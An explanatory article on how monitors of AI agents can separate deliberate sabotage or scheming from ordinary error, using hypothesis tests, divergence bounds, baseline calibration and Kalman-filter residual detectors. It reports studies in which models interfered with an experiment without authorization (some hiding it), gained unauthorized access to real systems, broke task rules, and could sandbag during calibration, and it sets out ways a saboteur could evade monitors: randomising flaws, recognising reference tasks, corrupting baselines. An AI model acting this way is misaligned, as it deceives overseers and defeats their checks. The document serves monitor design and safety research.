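# Can monitors tell deliberate AI subversion from ordinary error?

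## What a monitor has to tell apart

AI monitoring means examining what an AI system does, during or after its work, to catch harmful behavior. The monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, raises an alarm when it detects such behavior. Monitoring has become more important as companies give longer jobs to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, editing files and running programs with little human input. Agents make errors, but an agent might also do harm on purpose and keep that harm rare or ordinary-looking enough to pass for error.

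*Why did my model do that*, by Aditya and Gerson, begins with an imagined case in which an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent itself. Language models often do odd things, so the bug may not be sabotage, even though it looks like it. The agent may have misunderstood what the code was for, perhaps trimming a check because it seemed to slow the program down. Or it may have made an ordinary coding mistake, as it occasionally does in all kinds of code, and produced the same bug. As *Model Incrimination* argues, behavior alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can produce the same act and investigators have no ground truth about why a model acted.

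### Three questions about one bug

Anyone judging the bug has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. Does the agent's behavior differ from its baseline, the measured distribution of its behavior when it works honestly? Does the difference cause harm? Did the agent do it deliberately?

The answers can come apart in almost any combination. An update that makes an agent write longer comments moves its behavior away from the baseline and hurts nobody. An honest agent that ships a serious flaw every so often does harm without leaving its baseline at all. Deliberate departures vary too, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found when they placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment to which the agent had objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorization in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those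 it hid the interference; in the other eight it told the team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs and disclosed it every time. A monitor that scored only how far each experiment had strayed from its plan could not separate the hidden interventions from the open ones. (The rates themselves deserve caution. The researchers went looking for a scenario that would produce such behavior, and Gemini voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs.)

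Statistical detection directly shows only whether behavior differs from the baseline. If an agent's flaw rate doubles, a good test will detect the increase, but the cause could be harder tasks, a broken tool or a new model version. Investigators have to trace the consequences to learn whether the behavior caused harm. To learn whether it was intended, they have to examine what information the agent had, which alternatives were open to it, and what it does when the circumstances change a little.

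### Sabotage, scheming and mistake

Sabotage is harm to a task that an AI system causes knowingly, against the intent of those it works for. A mistake is a harmful act whose harm or impropriety the system did not recognize. This division by knowledge follows the distinction between "misalignment" and "mistakes" that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) drew at Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. They define knowing very broadly, to include a learned, "instinctive" bias and even a sincere belief, produced by training, that some harmful action is good. A system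 could therefore count as knowing without ever writing out a plan.

Scheming is the covert pursuit of a goal that the system's developers or users would reject. It can involve sabotage, but an agent that secretly collects passwords while doing its assigned work perfectly is scheming without sabotaging anything. Sabotage that the agent openly reports, such as wrecking a job, is not scheming.

Researchers define scheming differently. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires that the AI pursue its goal strategically as well as covertly, with complex plans of several steps. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) require only that behavior be both covert and misaligned, and they label behavior with just one of these features "scheming-related". The labeling guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) is stricter, requiring both concealment and a long-term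 goal of protecting itself or gaining power on the agent's part. The definition affects how many incidents are counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 in more than 183,000 transcripts people had posted on X, but that total includes scheming-related behavior, and the *SchemeArena* rule would presumably yield far fewer.

The claim that a system schemes also has three parts, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025): the system has goals that diverge from human ones, it tends to pursue them on its own, and it knows they diverge and so uses subterfuge. Each part needs its own evidence, and one bug in monitoring code is at most weak evidence for any of them.

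The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to do well when there is no adversary. They recommend testing, more capable models, staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action's safety. For an AI that knowingly does harm, they borrow from computer security and treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

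When an agent deletes files it should have kept, the right fix depends on whether it meant to. Requiring it to ask a person before any deletion probably solves the problem if it was confused, but an agent that wanted the files gone has a reason to look for a route the rule does not cover. Tests are also less reliable for a saboteur, which may behave well whenever it suspects a test, whereas a confused agent tends to err in realistic tests about as often as it does at work. Mistaking a confused agent for a saboteur does harm too, because locking it down wastes its work and makes the next alarm easier to dismiss.

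Some cases fit neither category well. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which would make them mistakes.

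After a fuller investigation, Anthropic changed its view. It concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real ("biased reasoning") and had continued the task even where that could do harm ("recklessness"). Investigators reran the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model's actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a person, this would be something like willful blindness, which a monitor will misclassify if it has to label every harmful act as either a mistake or sabotage.

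### The test between honest and subverted

Deciding whether an agent has departed from honest work is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the agent is honest. The alternative, H₁, is that it is subverted, meaning that its own goals or an outsider's tampering has turned it against its task. Engineers who study attacks on control systems frame the problem the same way. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017), a controller has to decide from the measurements it receives whether it is under attack.

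A monitor can err in two ways, by flagging honest behavior (a false alarm) or by failing to flag subverted behavior (a miss). Neither error rate means much without the other. A detector that always declares an attack will catch every attack, as Bai and colleagues note, but it is worthless because it also raises an alarm when there is no attack.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) compared the two errors a statistical test can make to those of a court, which may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimize the risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

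Their method rests on the likelihood ratio. Write P(x) for the probability of an observation x when the agent is honest, and Q(x) for its probability when the agent is subverted. The ratio is

Λ(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

A likelihood ratio Λ(x) of 10 means that the observation is ten times as probable from the subverted agent as from the honest one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that when both hypotheses are "simple", the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level. For a monitor, this means that at a chosen false-alarm rate, no rule detects more subverted agents than one that raises an alarm when Λ(x) passes a threshold.

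Each observation x that the designer adds to the alarm list raises the false-alarm rate by P(x) and the detection rate by Q(x). The designer therefore gets the highest detection rate by adding observations in order of Q(x)/P(x), from highest to lowest, until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

However, the lemma requires simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible observation. A monitor's designer can, with some effort, estimate P by watching honest work. Estimating Q is much harder, because nobody knows beforehand how a particular agent would sabotage a particular job. "Subverted" is what Neyman and Pearson call a composite hypothesis, a family of many distributions. For any one of these distributions, the lemma gives an upper limit on performance, which is how well a monitor would do if its designer already knew the saboteur's habits.

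A second limit concerns single cases. Neyman and Pearson took up an older dispute about whether a tight group of stars forms a real system or came together by chance. They argued that however small the probability of such a grouping by chance, that probability alone is no evidence of another cause. A test can instead offer a rule of behavior which ensures that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate limits how often a monitor flags honest agents, but it does not mean that a flagged agent is 99% likely to be guilty.

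### How far apart two distributions lie

How well even the best test can do depends on the distance between P and Q. Total variation distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any test can achieve:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)] = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

Here A is any set of observations on which a monitor might raise an alarm, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) equivalently describes the distance as one minus the overlap of the two distributions. When the distance is 0, no detector beats guessing. Bai and colleagues call this condition strict stealth.

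Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average evidence per observation, in log units, that separates one distribution from the other:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the subverted agent produces the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions match. It is also not symmetric, because D(P‖Q) averages over the honest agent's behavior instead and generally has a different value.

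For example, let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After one toss, the best test is to call the coin biased if it lands heads. This test flags the biased coin 60% of the time and the fair one 50% of the time, so the total variation distance is 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020.

Over 100 independent tosses, the KL divergence adds up to about 2.0. Total variation distance can't add up in the same way because it never exceeds 1. The best test is now to call the coin biased if it lands heads 56 or more times. This test correctly identifies the biased coin about 82% of the time and mislabels the fair one about 14% of the time. The total variation distance is the difference between these rates, a little above two thirds.

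Two inequalities connect the measures, and a designer can use them to turn a small divergence into a limit on how well any monitor of the same data can perform. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* lists one of them, Pinsker's inequality, among its tools. It states that TV ≤ √(D/2). For one toss it gives 0.1003, very close to the true 0.1. For 100 tosses it gives slightly more than 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a bound that is still useful for 100 tosses. The false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test must sum to at least about 0.69 · e^(−D), which is 0.09 in this case. The bound is loose, since the best test's sum is 0.31.

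### An agent with a 2% flaw rate

As an illustration, suppose a coding agent's honest work contains a serious flaw in 2% of tasks. A subverted version makes the same errors and plants a serious flaw in another 1% of tasks, for a total of 3%. Suppose also that the monitor knows both rates, that tasks are independent, and that the monitor sees only whether a task contains a serious flaw, because a planted flaw looks like an honest one. The last assumption has some support. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full transcripts did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged from benign research.

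| Result of one task | Honest agent | Subverted agent | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious flaw | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| No serious flaw | 98% | 97% | 0.99 |

If a task came back flawed, the odds of subversion would rise by a factor of 1.5. An operator who had put the chance of subversion at 1% would raise it to about 1.5%, and one who began at even odds would raise it to 60%. A clean task would be even weaker evidence, lowering the 1% only to 0.99%.

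The rule "raise an alarm on any flaw" has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 3%. The gap of one percentage point is the total variation distance, so no rule for a single task can widen it. The KL divergence is about 0.0022 per task, roughly a ninth of that from one toss of the 60% coin. Even if the sabotage were much cruder and the subverted agent produced serious flaws in 10% of its tasks, one flaw would raise the operator's probability of subversion from 1% to only just under 5%.

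Knowing for certain which version is running would not show whether a given flaw was deliberate. Two of every three flaws the subverted 3% agent produces are errors it would have made anyway, so a flaw picked at random is more likely to be a mistake than sabotage.

The bug in the monitoring code is more suspicious than a randomly chosen flaw because of its location. Suppose one in twenty honest flaws falls in oversight code, so that an honest agent produces one there in 0.1% of tasks, and suppose a saboteur puts all of its extra flaws there. The subverted agent then produces such a flaw in 1.1% of tasks, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 11. This is stronger evidence, but it depends on a guess about where the saboteur puts its flaws. If the extra flaws were distributed across the code like the honest ones, the ratio would still be 1.5. Even with a ratio of 11, an operator who initially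 put the probability of subversion at 1% would raise it to only 10%.

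## Measuring ordinary error first

The coding-agent example assumed an honest flaw rate of 2%. In practice, someone has to measure this rate for each agent and kind of work. The measurement also sets the monitor's noise envelope, the range of deviations so common in honest operation that the monitor has to tolerate them. A designer needs to know the causes of these deviations as well as their size, because several of the causes can change without anyone changing the agent.

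### Chance and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a probability, and the software running the model draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A different token early in a job can lead an agent to open a different file, reach a different diagnosis and make a different repair.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests to check the fixes. They tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, and ran each configuration through the benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs on the same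 bug often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt, but fixed 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

Setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the spread in these runs, although it should remove the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

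Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that identical requests get different answers because batch size varies, though engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, so the answer one user gets depends on how busy the server is. The lab gave a Qwen3 model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software whose arithmetic did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

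Rounding is most likely to change a model's output when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one case, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the model wrote a different word. Across the 12 setups, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. (The contest has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than three points.) Different answers to the same prompt are therefore not suspicious on their own.

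Even a large difference between two runs may mean little. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. On the paper's measure of predictive quality, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. If we can't tell from one run which model did the work, that run is also poor evidence that a model has changed.

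Newer models also vary between runs, but by very different amounts. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on web applications that keep changing. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for its Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a noise envelope that suited Opus 4.8 would probably be several times too wide for Fable 5.

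### Hard tasks, vague instructions and limited ability

Task difficulty affects both how often an agent errs and how much its results vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the greatest variance on complex tasks that span several applications, where each extra decision gives two runs another chance to diverge. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

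A change in the mix of tasks can raise an agent's flaw rate as much as sabotage would. Suppose an honest agent produces a serious flaw in 1% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones. When a fifth of its tasks are hard, its overall flaw rate is 2%. If two fifths of the tasks in its next project are hard, the rate rises to 3%, the same as the subverted agent's rate in the earlier example.

Some apparent errors come from unclear instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of desktop-computer tasks to state plainly what would count as success. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose less, from 70.2% to 73.1%. Removing randomness from sampling helped less consistently, making two smaller models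 more reliable but a third less reliable. The rewritten instructions drew on the scripts that graded the tasks, so some of the original failures were probably reasonable readings that the grader rejected. A monitor that grades an agent against a vague request will also count some reasonable readings as errors.

An agent may also fail consistently because it is unable to do the task. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), where agents must improve code without changing its function, an agent using GPT-4.1 had an improvement score of 0.0 in all five runs. Across the 8,000 runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right more often on tasks where they took the same actions each time (82–87%) than on tasks where their actions varied a lot (41–65%), but this reversed on hard tasks. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, the automatic grader marked 52 wrong, and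 about 70% of those 52 were real errors.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

An error that comes and goes between runs seems to need a different explanation from one that always returns. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They started from a standard identity in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The team's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance, summed over all questions:

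error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

The calculation is simplest for code. Each unit test, a small automatic check on one part of a program, scores 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a share p of the runs, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose an agent attempts a task with three unit tests 30 times:

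| Unit test | Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 24 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.347 | 0.053 |

The error-incoherence is 0.053/0.40, or about 0.13, because most of the error comes from test C, which the agent always fails. If its developers fix the problem behind C and change nothing else, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.067, while error-incoherence rises to 0.80. The agent is much better, and its remaining errors are mostly random.

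Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples for each question. They used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three samples each. On multiple-choice questions they replaced the squared terms with KL divergences. Bias was the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and variance was the average divergence between that average and the individual predictions. The main models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family in several sizes.

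The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions where it reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone can't explain this, even though models think longer about hard questions and make more mistakes on them. When the team split the samples for each question at the median length, the longer half showed considerably higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was similar. However, the team didn't assign the lengths at random, and a run may become long because it has gone wrong.

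The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest group, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimizer, and bias fell faster than variance as these models grew. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

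*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study's abstract stresses the experiments in which larger models became less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved. It also objects that the measure ignores the amount of error, so a nearly perfect model could score as highly "incoherent". In the comments, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between samples and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They maintained that the size results show that more capable models do not reliably make more consistent errors, and this weaker claim seems right. The models are also old by now, since Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025.

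### Why variance does not mean innocence

Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures dominated by bias will look like misalignment, and failures dominated by variance will look like industrial accidents. However, scattered errors can be deliberate and repeated errors can be unintentional, so the designer of a monitor can't infer intent from this pattern alone.

For a single pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate p, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. Suppose the coding agent's honest flaws are random, so that every task has a 2% chance of a serious flaw on each run. Its error-incoherence is then 0.98. If the subverted version plants flaws at random in another 1% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.97. Nearly all of the subverted version's error counts as variance, including the third that is deliberate.

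An adversary may have good reason to randomize. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is a random mixture of moves, so a perfect player would score as incoherent on the measure. A member of the research team argued in reply to the post that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it keeps achieving the same unwanted outcome. This is plausible if the researcher happens to measure the outcome the schemer wants. But the decomposition compares each answer with the correct one, and a saboteur could break different things in different runs for the same purpose.

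Honest errors can be consistent. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, and on 19 of the tasks all five repairs were wrong. Its wrong repairs to the same bug scored 0.85 for textual similarity, compared with 0.53 for repairs to unrelated bugs. The model had apparently misread the bug report in the same way each time. Asking it to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate only slightly, from 44.4% to 46.0%.

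Mehta's counts also allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence for a model newer than those in the original study. GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 runs. Of these failures, 95 came from the 19 tasks it never solved, which contribute no variance. The other 44 came from tasks it solved at least once in five tries, where variance's share of the error equals the success rate, which is at most 0.8 for any task with a failure. Variance therefore accounts for no more than about a quarter of GPT-5's measured error. The rest is bias, so someone who equated bias with intent would conclude that most of its failures were sabotage.

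The same data suggest comparing repeated errors across models. On seven of the tasks, at least three of the four models submitted a wrong repair in every run. When models from different companies fail the same task this way, a misleading bug report is a more likely explanation than a shared plan. This check has limits, because only one model failed this way on another 16 tasks, and an unusual misreading is not evidence of intent.

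Variance, like bias, has more than one cause. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong reply, argues that error-incoherence combines at least three mechanisms that need different fixes. For a monitor, the measure is useful mainly for deciding how to gather data. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several o4-mini answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Rerunning a task will therefore expose occasional slips but not a consistent misreading of the task, which will recur in each run.

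### Calibrating the baseline

A baseline is useful only to the extent that its tasks match the agent's real work in type, difficulty, length, tools and clarity of instructions. Designers should also record the flaw rate separately for each level of difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a monitor calibrated to both rates would not flag a 3% flaw rate on the harder project.

The designers then choose a statistic, the quantity that the monitor will compute from the agent's behavior, such as the share of tasks with a serious flaw. They should choose it on one set of honest runs and calibrate it on another. Suppose they try 20 alarm rules on 500 honest tasks, and every rule has a true false-alarm rate of 2%. Each rule should raise about ten alarms, but if the rules err independently, the one with the fewest will typically raise about five by chance. Designers who pick that rule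 and calibrate it on the same 500 tasks will estimate its false-alarm rate at 1%, half the true value. Testing the rule on a fresh set of honest tasks would reveal the mistake.

The measured rate also needs a margin of error. A common choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the designers see k flaws in n tasks, the 95% interval runs from p_low to p_high, where

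P(k or more flaws in n tasks, if the true rate is p_low) = 0.025

P(k or fewer flaws in n tasks, if the true rate is p_high) = 0.025

At a true rate below p_low, a count as high as k would be a surprise, and at a rate above p_high, a count as low as k would be. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works even when flaws are rare, and over many repetitions its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. If designers count 200 flaws in 10,000 honest tasks, the estimate is 2% and the interval is roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Smaller samples with the same flaw rate leave much more doubt:

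| Flaws | Honest tasks | 95% interval for the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 200 | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

With 1,000 tasks, the designers could not rule out an honest flaw rate of 3%, so they could not use the flaw rate to distinguish the sabotage in the earlier example from ordinary error. Even after 300 tasks with no flaws, the true rate could be as high as 1%, by a one-sided 95% bound.

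These intervals assume that results are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. Suppose the 10,000 honest results come from 1,000 tasks that the agent ran ten times each, and that it failed 20 tasks every time and passed the rest every time. The designers would count 200 flaws but have only 1,000 independent observations, so the correct interval would be the wider one, 1.2% to 3.1%. Mehta's results are close to this case, since for almost every task and model, either all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Designers will therefore usually learn more from running new tasks than from repeating old ones.

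Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine passes through the 500-task benchmark to detect a gain of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect a gain of one point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed, for declines as well as gains.

### When the baseline drifts or was never honest

A baseline can go out of date as the system or its work changes. With a hosted model, the customer can fix the model's name and the version of the agent program, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the software build, server load and routing behind that name can change at any time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that new processors, drivers and software libraries can alter the low-level arithmetic. The work can change too. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' delay-prediction programs on flights from a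 later year, two thirds of the improvement over the starting code disappeared. Those later scores would have made the agents appear to have gotten worse, though they had done nothing new.

Operators can detect some drift by rerunning a fixed set of reference tasks on a schedule. If the flaw rate rises on real work but stays level on the reference tasks, the work has probably become harder. If both rates rise, something about the agent or the system running it has changed, and the baseline needs to be re-examined. A saboteur that recognized the reference tasks could defeat this check.

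Updating the baseline automatically from recent work is convenient but risky. If a monitor compares each month's flaw rate with the previous month's and tolerates a relative increase of 10%, an agent that starts at 2% and increases its rate by that much every month will reach about 6.3% after a year without triggering an alarm. Also comparing each month's rate with the original baseline prevents this, but causes more false alarms when the work itself has changed.

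The baseline may also contain misconduct. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka examined the code from their 312 repeated runs and found that ten runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had broken the task's rules on using data. They made no claim about intent. A designer who used all 312 runs as a baseline without reading the code would train the monitor to treat rule-breaking in about 3% of runs, including the highest-scoring ones, as normal.

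The worst case is a model that is already subverted when calibration begins. Suppose it plants extra flaws at the same rate during calibration as afterward. The designers count about 300 flaws in 10,000 tasks and compute a confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 3.4%, which excludes the honest rate of 2%. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Because the model's later behavior matches the baseline, no test that compares the two can do better than guessing. A model that worked honestly during calibration and began its sabotage later would be easier to catch, since its baseline would reflect only ordinary error. If a model deliberately underperformed during calibration, monitors would later accept a wider range of error as ordinary.

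Designers therefore need a reason, independent of the baseline, to trust its source. They could use human programmers or an older model that they have more grounds to trust, but then the comparison also reflects differences in ability. If the older model accidentally produces serious flaws in 5% of tasks, a new model with a rate of 3% looks like an improvement, even if a third of its flaws are deliberate.

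## Choosing what to compare and where to set the alarm

Measuring a flaw rate takes hundreds or thousands of tasks, and it records only whether each task was flawed. Engineers who monitor pumps, reactors and power lines get more from each observation because they predict it first. A model of the healthy system forecasts the next measurement, and the monitor subtracts this forecast from the actual reading to get the residual. It divides the residual by its normal size and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

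*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes a standard version that covers both broken and falsified sensors. A Kalman filter makes the forecasts by keeping a running estimate of the system's state and correcting it after every measurement.

### A water tank with a noisy gauge

Suppose a gauge measures the water level in a tank once a minute. The level wanders a little because inflow and outflow never balance exactly, and the gauge is imprecise:

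level: x(k+1) = x(k) + v(k), where v has variance 1 cm²

reading: y(k) = x(k) + η(k), where η has variance 2 cm²

The residual r and the filter's next forecast x̂ are

r(k) = y(k) − x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + L · r(k)

The gain L sets how far the filter moves toward each new reading. If P is the variance of the forecast's error, the best gain is L = P/(P + 2), so the filter gives the gauge more weight when the forecast is less certain. Each reading lowers the variance by P²/(P + 2), and the level's wandering adds 1 before the next reading. The decrease and increase are equal when P = 2, which gives L = ½. The residual includes both the forecast's error and the gauge's, so its variance is 2 + 2 = 4 and its standard deviation is 2 cm.

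The raw readings would be awkward to test because each one depends on the level a minute earlier. The residuals are much easier to test. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson, 2018) explains that the scaled residuals of a healthy system with normally distributed noise average zero, have a variance of one and are independent of each other.

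The monitor squares the scaled residual to get z = r²/4. In a healthy tank, z follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. An operator can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold, as *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63. If the filter forecasts 100 cm and the gauge reads 103 cm, z is 2.25, so no alarm sounds, and the next forecast is 101.5 cm. A reading of 106 cm would give z = 9 and set off the alarm.

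With several sensors, the monitor combines all the residuals into one number and sets the threshold from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) uses a threshold of 16.75 for five sensors and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Now suppose someone tampers with the tank's gauge so that it reads 4 cm too high. The chance of catching this on the first false reading depends heavily on the threshold:

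| False-alarm rate | Threshold for z | Residual needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the 4 cm error at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.84 | 3.92 cm | 20 minutes | 52% |
| 1% | 6.63 | 5.15 cm | 100 minutes | 28% |
| 0.1% | 10.83 | 6.58 cm | 17 hours | 10% |

The fourth column is one divided by the false-alarm rate, a relation that *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) gives for detectors of this kind. This column is often the easiest to use for choosing a threshold, because operators can usually say how many false alarms a day their staff could handle, even if they don't know whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable.

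A lower threshold also limits the damage that goes unnoticed. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) assumes that noise has a known maximum size, so a high enough threshold causes no false alarms. Lowering the threshold from that level proportionally lowers the bound on the error an undetected attacker can cause. In many of the 1,000 simulated systems, lowering it by a quarter added few false alarms.

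The chi-squared alarm uses no information about the attack and responds only to residuals that are too large for a healthy system. Murguia and Ruths considered a likelihood ratio, but that requires knowing Q, the distribution of residuals under attack, and an attacker can produce almost any distribution.

### When the predictor learns the error

The filter in the tank example treats the false readings as evidence of the water level, so it moves its forecast toward them. The average residual is 4 cm on the first false reading, 2 cm on the second and 1 cm on the third. On the third reading, the alarm is only about twice as likely to sound as in a healthy tank. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor has about a one in three chance of sounding an alarm during the three readings. After them, the filter's estimate of the level is wrong by 3.5 cm on average, and the residuals look almost normal.

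Dong and Teixeira found a similar effect in a simulated building with six rooms and five temperature sensors, three of which an attacker controlled. When they added the constant error hardest for a Kalman filter to detect, the alarm statistic rose above the threshold only briefly, although the temperature estimates stayed wrong. An arbitrary error with a comparable effect on the estimates kept the statistic above the threshold.

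They proved that the Kalman filter is the best choice for detecting such an error at the moment it begins. For later moments, they designed predictors that correct themselves differently and kept the statistic above the threshold even under the errors hardest for them to detect. The most accurate predictor is therefore not always the best for a monitor. A baseline that updates itself from an agent's recent work has the same weakness as the filter.

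### What could predict an AI agent's behavior

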